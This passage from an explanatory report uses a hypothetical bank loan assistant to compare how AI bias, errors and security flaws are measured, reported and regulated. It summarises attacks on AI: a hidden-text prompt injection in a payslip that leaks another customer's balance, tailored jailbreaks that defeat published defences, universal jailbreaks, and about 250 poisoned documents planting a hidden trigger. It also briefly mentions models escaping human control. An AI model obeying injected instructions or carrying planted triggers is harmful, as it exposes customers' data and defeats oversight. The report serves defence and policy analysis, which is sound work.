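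1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent,

and after 300 attempts it is 95 per cent. A report of "1 per cent" and a report of "63 per cent" can describe the same assistant.

A system may still be vulnerable even if every red-team attempt fails. By the same approximation as before, 300 failed attempts put the upper bound on the success rate near 1 per cent per attempt. At that upper bound, an attacker no better than the red team could still have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts.

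Real attempts are not independent. Repeating one failed trick 100 times may gain nothing, and someone who studies each refusal may do much better than the formula predicts. Measuring whole campaigns is therefore safer. In the illustration, 20 testers each get 100 uploads, and 7 of them obtain another customer's details. The team reports 7 out of 20, along with the testers' knowledge, time and tools.

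The two kinds of figure differed widely in a large public competition. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Andy Zou and colleagues describe 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. Only about 3 per cent succeeded, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade by the worst result and also flag whether a failure is isolated or systemic. They hold that, in a regulated setting, a single proven leak of identifying data may deserve a severe rating, however rarely such leaks occur. Their scheme lists one customer's data reaching another customer as a separate way for personal information to leak, but they have not yet built a test for it. They show this gap in the scheme, so an auditor of the loan assistant would at least know that a test was missing.

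### One risk register

The team enters its findings in the bank's existing risk register, a list of risks with an owner and a plan for each. This fits the OCC's advice that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI can increase or change the operational, compliance and credit risks that a bank already has. Using the register also helps the findings reach senior managers. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains how such registers can feed into the risk profile of the whole organisation.

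| Finding | Evidence | Owner of the fix | Fix | What the fix could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven referrals | 60 against 42 per 100 applicants; missed overtime | Head of lending, with the developer | Train the payslip reader on more hourly workers' payslips | Accuracy on other documents; new training data is also a new opening for poisoning |
| Wrong repayment fee | 6 errors in 300 targeted questions | Head of customer service | Make the assistant look up the price list before it answers | Anyone who can edit the price list can now plant instructions in it |
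| Leaked balance | 7 of 20 attack campaigns succeeded | Head of information security | Turn payslips into images so that the assistant reads only visible text; open only the applicant's own file | Misread figures, especially on crowded payslips |

The three rates measure different things, so the bank can't add them or rank them by size. It has to compare the consequences, such as how many people each failure affects and whether the bank can put it right. The bank is responsible for all three outcomes, but only the developer can retrain the payslip reader. If the contract doesn't give the bank a right to such repairs, the head of lending can't fix a problem she is responsible for.

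The last column shows why everything needs retesting after each change. The third fix turns the page into an image, which makes white text on a white page disappear and stops the trick that leaked the balance. But the assistant then has to read figures from a picture, and in the Google team's tests of simple questions, misread images caused most of the wrong answers. Hourly workers' payslips have more lines to misread, so the referral gap could widen while the security team reported a success.

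Rerunning the matched applications and the 3,000 questions takes little work, because the team already has the pairs and the answers. Attack tests take more, since a red team has to repeat the old attacks and look for ways around the new defence. After the relaunch, monitoring replaces some of this testing. Morrison Foerster reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm, so the bank should track its overall error rate and set an alarm for any reply that contains a second customer's name.

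### How well audits and red teams work

The clearest evidence that a bias audit can change products comes from face recognition. A year after *Gender Shades*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested products from the three companies it had named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women. The comparison isn't an experiment, and the named companies knew what the next test would look like, but their products improved most on the group for which they had done worst.

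Those results were public, but Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match are legally privileged. When an audit does find a problem, someone with power over the system has to act on it, and the fix has to last. British police chiefs reversed their own remedy a month after introducing it.

Red teaming is good at finding weaknesses but poor at showing that none remain. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their inventors' own tests, but the tailored attacks got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

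The effort needed to break a system's safeguards is often more informative than the success rate. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, for every system it had tested. The success rate therefore showed no improvement, but the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for requests for help with biological weapons rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

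Different red teams' findings can be hard to compare. Michael Feffer and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that organisations used the term "red-teaming" for exercises with very different aims, methods and participants, and had no common standard for what to report. If a vendor tells the bank it has "red-teamed" the assistant, the bank should ask for the threat model, the number of attempts and what the testers could not try.

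### A fault found after the relaunch

Three months after the relaunch, a debt-advice charity notices that the assistant refuses many of the charity's clients who are paid weekly. The developer's software, which other banks also use, assumes monthly pay when a payslip doesn't state the pay period. It therefore calculates a weekly worker's income as less than a quarter of the true amount.

If this were an ordinary security flaw, the charity could report it privately to the vendor and agree on a date for publication, often 90 days later. The vendor would write a patch, and the flaw would get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. EchoLeak, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. Security staff, scanners and vendors all use these numbers, so everyone who runs the software can check whether a flaw affects them.

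Reporting systems for bias and error are less well established. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" the reporting of software vulnerabilities. They compared twelve reporting systems run by AI companies, security bodies and incident databases. Some accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems allow anonymous reports. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn everyone therefore has to fill in many separate forms, and the charity would first have to find out that the forms exist.

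Twitter experimented with more open reporting in 2021, when it paid prizes to people who found bias in the program that cropped users' photographs. The winning entry showed that the program favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of more than security flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to share reports with everyone affected.

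FLARE-AI is an attempt to build part of this. Its form accepts any *flaw*, which Longpre and colleagues define broadly enough to include problems that involve no malice and have not yet hurt anyone. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess. The answers determine which further questions appear. The reporter can then send one machine-readable report to several developers, security bodies and databases.

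The charity would answer yes to the first question, because people have lost loans. It might answer no to the second, but the same error that is unfair to weekly workers also makes fraud possible. A dishonest applicant could delete the dates from an annual statement, and the software would read a year's pay as a month's. If the report reaches only the developer's fairness staff, they may fix the error for weekly payslips but not for annual statements.

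Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try early versions of the system. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason the system doesn't store reports centrally.

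### What incident databases record

The charity could also report the refusals to an incident database. The best-known, the AI Incident Database, gives each incident a number. Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, is Incident 6. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) traces this numbering system to the CVE list and US records of aviation accidents. Unlike a CVE number, which identifies a weakness that a vendor can repair, an incident number identifies something that happened. If twenty banks refuse weekly workers because of one fault, the database may have twenty incidents, one or none, and no entry for the fault itself.

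Any harm to the bank's refused applicants will most likely never appear in an incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then pick up the report and decide that it fits their definitions. If half of all cases passed each filter, fewer than 2 per cent would pass all six. Dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is the most likely to be included. Cases of algorithmic bias that people take to court have a moderate chance, but most of the bank's refused applicants will never go to court.

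Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to count. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts effects such as growing dependence on a chatbot, because they seldom produce a reportable event. The databases also rely on news coverage, which favours large companies in English-speaking countries, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cautions about its own 1,901 incidents. The number of incidents linked to a company is therefore a poor measure of how often its systems fail.

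Incident counts also don't account for how much AI systems are used. Sean McGregor, who leads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, compares this to road safety, where self-driving cars can have more accidents in total because there are more of them, even as each mile becomes safer. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) argues that researchers can estimate, though with difficulty, whether harm and use are rising or falling. For now, the databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does. Research on learning from them is at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), partly because comparing incidents requires a common classification.

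### NIST's workshop on incidents

In May 2026 NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. Its report, IR 8621, came out in November and covers attacks, misuse and malfunction together. NIST plans to update its guidance on responding to incidents, explore ways to help model developers, improve information sharing, and clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do. Clarifying those responsibilities would settle whether the developer or the bank has to tell the other banks about the payslip fault.

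Nelson (2026) told the workshop, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, that NIST's existing guidance dates back to 1991 and is for cybersecurity incidents. In the organisers' opening talk, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) distinguished incidents in which AI is under attack from those in which its use or failure causes harm. The organisers proposed two separate strands of work. The first would update the cybersecurity guidance, and the second would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

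This division depends on whether someone has compromised the AI, not on whether they intended harm. Using a chatbot to plan a crime belongs in the second category, along with hallucinations, because the criminal has not compromised the AI. McGregor, however, counts this misuse as a security incident if the developer had set up the model to refuse such requests.

The uneven referrals do not clearly belong to either strand. They involve no attack, and the opening talk's examples of malfunction include hallucination and sycophancy but not bias. The working definition is broad enough to cover any harm from a malfunction, but a focus on national security would exclude most refused loans. These were early proposals, so the final guidance may be broader.

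Companies also have different incentives to report the two kinds of failure. McGregor observes that they already cooperate on security, since a warning about an attack helps them all. A record of a product's accidents helps engineers improve it but can help a customer sue. Some laws require reports regardless. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests borrowing from aviation, where people can report what went wrong without being publicly identified. She proposes an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, a compulsory federal collection of first-hand reports, and a register of AI systems set up before anything goes wrong. An investigator could then use the register to find which other banks use the faulty payslip software and warn them, even if none of their refused applicants had complained.

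## How do laws and public bodies divide the work?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires reports and a register like those Turri proposes for the United States, for systems it classes as *high-risk*. It covers bias, error and attack in one set of rules. The United States has no equivalent federal law. An applicant there who suspects bias relies mainly on anti-discrimination law, while separate data security laws protect the bank's customer files.

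### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The part of the loan assistant that sorts applications would probably qualify, but a separate chatbot that only quoted fees probably wouldn't. Most duties fall on the *provider* (roughly, the developer), which builds a system or has it built, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

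Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The loan assistant's developer would have to consider the effects of having data on only 800 past borrowers from the smaller group, and whether bank staff recorded defaults in the same way for everyone.

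The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and requires the provider to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The article covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example through backups. Paragraph 5 requires resilience to unauthorised third parties who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. It mentions data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

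Some accidental changes don't look like faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, which can change the format of the images a model receives. The bank would have the same problem if a large employer redesigned its payslips.

Paragraph 4 also addresses bias. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk of a *feedback loop*, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The bank has such a loop, because it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. But this part of paragraph 4 may not apply if the assistant stays fixed until the developer trains a new version. The developer would then have to treat the loop as a bias in the data under Article 10.

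| Duty | What the provider has to show | Possible evidence for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in data (Article 10) | It has examined its datasets and dealt with harmful biases | Number of borrowers in each group; how staff recorded defaults; error rates by group |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | The system is accurate enough for its purpose, and the instructions state how accurate | Errors in a random sample of real applications |
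| Errors and feedback loops (Article 15, paragraph 4) | The system copes with faults and changed conditions | Results on bad scans and unfamiliar payslips; a backup for outages |
| Attacks (Article 15, paragraph 5) | The system withstands people who try to manipulate it | A threat model; results of attempts with hidden text and false records |

The Act sets no numerical limit for any of these duties. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, but they are late.

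Article 10 deals with datasets, so it doesn't cover the loan officer who reads too much into a low ranking. Article 14, on human oversight, partly covers this case. It requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15 plainly covers the applicant who hid text in a payslip. Whether it covers the clerk who marks repaid loans as defaults is open to dispute, because the clerk works for the bank and has permission to edit the records. The article's reference to data poisoning suggests that the developer should guard against such a clerk too.

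*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. One amendment repeats a shortcut from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk AI system covered by that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the corresponding requirements in that law. The amendments contain no similar shortcut for bias in credit scoring. A developer could therefore deal with security under a general product law and with bias under the AI Act, even though the AI Act covers both.

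### Collecting ethnicity data to find bias

Counting referrals by ethnic group requires data on the applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, health and religion as *special categories* of personal data and mostly forbids organisations from processing them. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, so the bank could now count the referrals itself.

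The conditions are strict. The bank must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It has to protect the records, for example by replacing names with codes, and document who has access. It can't pass the data to other parties, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These safeguards make sense, because a list of loan applicants by ethnic group would be valuable to a thief. But they also make it harder to check for bias. The ban on access by other parties could prevent an outside auditor from repeating the bank's count, and after deleting the data, the bank would have to collect them again to test the next version. Article 4a also only permits the bank to use the data to look for bias and does not require it to look.

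### Reports of serious incidents

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. A provider normally has up to 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for an infringement that affects people in several countries or for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If time is short, the provider may submit an incomplete report first.

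A serious incident can be a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Bias is reportable as a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit these reports to breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

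The bank's referral gap is less clear-cut than these examples, because the assistant still refers 42 of every 100 applicants from the second group. The draft doesn't specify how large a gap must be before a provider has to report it. The leaked balance affects one customer, so it is probably too small in scale to qualify as a serious incident. But EU data protection law separately requires leaks of personal data to be reported, normally within 72 hours. The wrong fee would hardly ever qualify as a serious incident.

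Some companies already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, so for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Reports of security incidents and discrimination may then go to different authorities. The authority that receives a report of discrimination must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and those bodies can obtain the provider's documentation through that authority. This could give them the kind of evidence that the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* have struggled to get.

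### When the EU duties begin

The duties in Articles 10 and 15 were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Because standards and national authorities weren't ready, the EU postponed them in the July amendments:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them

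The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Older systems may be exempt for longer. If the developer has put the loan assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once the developer significantly changes its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

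Sources give different dates for the start of incident reporting. The European Commission's web page for the draft guidance, *AI Act* (2025), gives August 2026, but it predates the amendments. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The central bank's dates are more plausible, because the official amendment postpones Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers no systems. On a literal reading, however, reporting began in August 2026, because the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the reporting duty is in Article 73, in another chapter.

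Applicants in the EU already have some protection. EU equality law forbids *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. A claimant doesn't have to prove intent. The closest US concept is disparate impact, and the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it.

### Disparate impact in the United States

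On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. McGuireWoods' *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI* (2025) quotes the order's aim to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. Agencies then began to change their rules.

Many of those rules implement Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. These include hospitals and universities that may use AI to choose patients or students. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, by Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), reports that the department will no longer investigate such claims. The Commerce Department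 made the same change in an April 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed in June. The Labor Department (reported by HR Dive) and the Department of Health and Human Services (reported by LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people) did the same in July.

Private plaintiffs can't easily fill this gap. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Only agencies could enforce those regulations, and the agencies have now removed them.

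For the bank, the change in lending rules matters more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and since 1977 the regulation that implements it had referred to an *effects test*, another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated the test, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by then the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley.

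Federal enforcement against bias now depends on intent, much as Lin and colleagues' definition of a security failure does. Investigators could still act against the clerk who falsifies one group's records, but they would find no evidence of intent behind the assistant's original referral gap, because nobody planned it.

Supporters of the change argue that the law's text forbids only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushes organisations to balance their decisions by race. That pressure can be real, since equal selection rates may force an employer to choose unqualified people. But disparate-impact law allows unequal rates when the practice that causes them is justified. An employer, for example, can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the employer refused an equally effective alternative that was less discriminatory.

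NCLC, a US centre for consumer law, objects that the lending rule breaks with 50 years of consistent decisions by Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension in federal policy, because the Attorney General recommended in July 2025 that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral-looking criteria, and a few months later her department dropped liability for that impact. The combination has some logic, since an organisation may have to measure a criterion's effects to discover that somebody is using it as a proxy for race.

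The federal changes don't end disparate-impact liability everywhere. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that handles complaints against employers, decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases, but workers can still sue. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. In lending, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may reject the bureau's interpretation. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

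Other rules cover the leaked balance, and the order on disparate impact doesn't affect them. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks to protect customer records, state laws require companies to tell customers about many data breaches, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes breaking into computers a crime. Consumer protection law may apply to the wrong fee if the assistant misled customers. The bank may therefore deal with different laws and officials for each of its three failures.

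### Colorado's new law

Colorado tried to regulate bias in AI directly. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, which covered unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. The state postponed the Act and then replaced it. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original law was due to take effect on 30 June. The new law had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

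Colorado's SB 26-189 applies to technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Instead, it requires documentation and transparency and gives consumers certain rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares these rights to those in the federal credit reporting law and says companies will have to give satisfactory explanations of decisions made with AI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

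An explanation could help the applicant whose payslip the assistant misread, because she could see that the income figure was wrong. But it wouldn't reveal the gap between groups, and the new law no longer requires companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in advance.

Companies can still face discrimination claims. Goodwin notes that the law covers financial services and prevents developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for such claims. Neither the bank nor its software supplier could therefore leave the whole problem to the other. EPIC, a US privacy group, describes the change in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) as a repeal of significant parts of the country's first law of its kind.

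### New names for the safety institutes

Governments also divide the work among their own research bodies. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and its early test plans included societal harms such as biased outputs. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute.

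Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle assigned those subjects to other work in his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge and a programme on AI assurance (checking that AI systems work as they should).

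In the letter, "security" covers the most serious dangers, whatever their cause. Kyle warns that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so the institute can study a model that escapes human control even if no attacker is involved. A bias that an attacker plants is a security failure in the technical sense, but the letter doesn't make clear whether it falls within the institute's remit.

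The two programmes that Kyle named are much narrower than a testing institute. The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a grant competition that chose four projects in 2024, including one on bias in automated CV screening. The assurance programme led to a government plan in September 2025 to develop a market of independent auditors, with an £11 million innovation fund. Auditors could eventually test systems such as the loan assistant for bias, but the plan doesn't assign any public body to test leading models for it. The letter also doesn't assign anyone to measure ordinary wrong answers, unless assurance includes that.

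The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. Three months earlier, *Wired* had reported that NIST had dropped references to AI safety and fairness from its instructions to the institute's outside partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead.

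### What "ideological bias" means

In US federal policy, "ideological bias" means a political slant in what a model writes. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". An executive order from the same month, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles for models that agencies buy. The first, *truth-seeking*, is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, *ideological neutrality*, is that a model should not favour doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

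The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and Vikings. This is a factual error, and it may result from an attempt to correct another bias, image generators' tendency to show mostly White men in some roles. A developer can therefore introduce one kind of bias while reducing the other.

The two meanings of bias call for different measurements. The bank checks for harmful bias in lending by comparing decisions about similar applicants from different groups, while a tester checks for political slant by comparing answers to matched requests from opposing sides. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published a test that prompts a model to argue for each side of a political issue and measures whether it helps both equally. The loan assistant could pass this test and still have its referral gap.

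The order's description of DEI in AI partly overlaps with harmful bias, because it includes discrimination by race or sex. But it also includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", and NIST uses similar ideas about people's judgement and institutions to explain where AI bias comes from. The order applies to the models that agencies buy, so it doesn't prevent a developer from testing a lending system for systemic bias.

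Another executive order, in December 2025, treated the two meanings as conflicting. It criticised Colorado's original law on the ground that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. This objection is strongest when a model states a fact. Referring an applicant to a loan officer is a decision, and the bank can change how it makes that decision without having the assistant state anything false. Where past prejudice has distorted the labels, a correction may also make the model's predictions more accurate.

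In September 2025, the US centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for both security and political slant. It found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using US models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the US models did.

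### The argument over the narrower remit

Kyle's main argument is the severity of security risks. He points to a clear upward trend in AI capabilities that matter for national security over the 18 months before his letter. A biological attack could kill many people at once, and no court could put that right, whereas a bank can reconsider a refused loan. He also argues that a focused institute can build the scientific evidence policymakers need.

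Another consideration is that few people have the expertise to judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, and those who do seldom know much about equality law. The institute works with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. When the institute was renamed, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Research on hiring tools gives another reason for the split, though Kyle doesn't use it. Karvonen and Marks found that models which looked fair with a bare prompt favoured some groups once the prompt included realistic company details. Much of the bias therefore depends on how each employer or bank sets up its system, and an institute that tests models before release could easily miss it. Dangerous knowledge about weapons depends more on the model, so one good test can inform everyone who uses it.

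The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the change. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, and warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed. In his letter, Kyle answers this concern by naming other programmes. The AI Security Institute can test some companies' models before release, and its predecessor started with £100 million. The grant competition and the plan for an audit market offer no such access and far less money, which weakens Kyle's reply.

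British public bodies can still act on bias. The Equality Act 2010 forbids indirect discrimination, and both the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, can investigate AI systems. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of police face recognition also show that a government can commission good measurements of bias without an AI institute. But the same case shows a risk of dividing responsibility, because the data protection regulator learned of the bias long after the police did.

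The severity argument also leaves out correlated bias, where each bank's refusal is a modest harm but the same applicants may be unable to borrow anywhere. A central body can notice this more easily than banks that each examine only their own decisions. That body would have to test the model with realistic lending prompts, which takes more work than asking it a fixed set of questions.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, thought the change set back ethics in AI development and weakened the UK's international influence. The announcement came three days after the UK and the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. A defender could answer that specialised work on security can also earn influence, since other governments want its results. Neither side has offered much evidence, and the UK's influence matters less to a refused applicant than whether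 anyone tests the system.

Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a US organisation that studies the power of technology companies, question whether governments have chosen the right security risks to focus on. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that attention to AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction had displaced discussion of present military uses, such as surveillance and choosing targets. Personal data in a commercial model's training set can become a security problem when the military uses the model. A government could respond by widening its security programme to cover such uses, without making bias part of the programme again.

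Bias would still be part of that work, because a targeting system may misidentify some groups more often than others, and the people it misidentifies may die. Severity alone therefore doesn't justify leaving bias out. The stronger reason for the split is that testing most systems for bias requires someone who knows the setting. That reason holds only if a public body or the deployer does the testing.

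Data poisoning raises the same difficulty. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models of very different sizes. The trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is easy to recognise. If an attacker used the method to plant a bias instead, a security team alone might not find out whom the bias had harmed.
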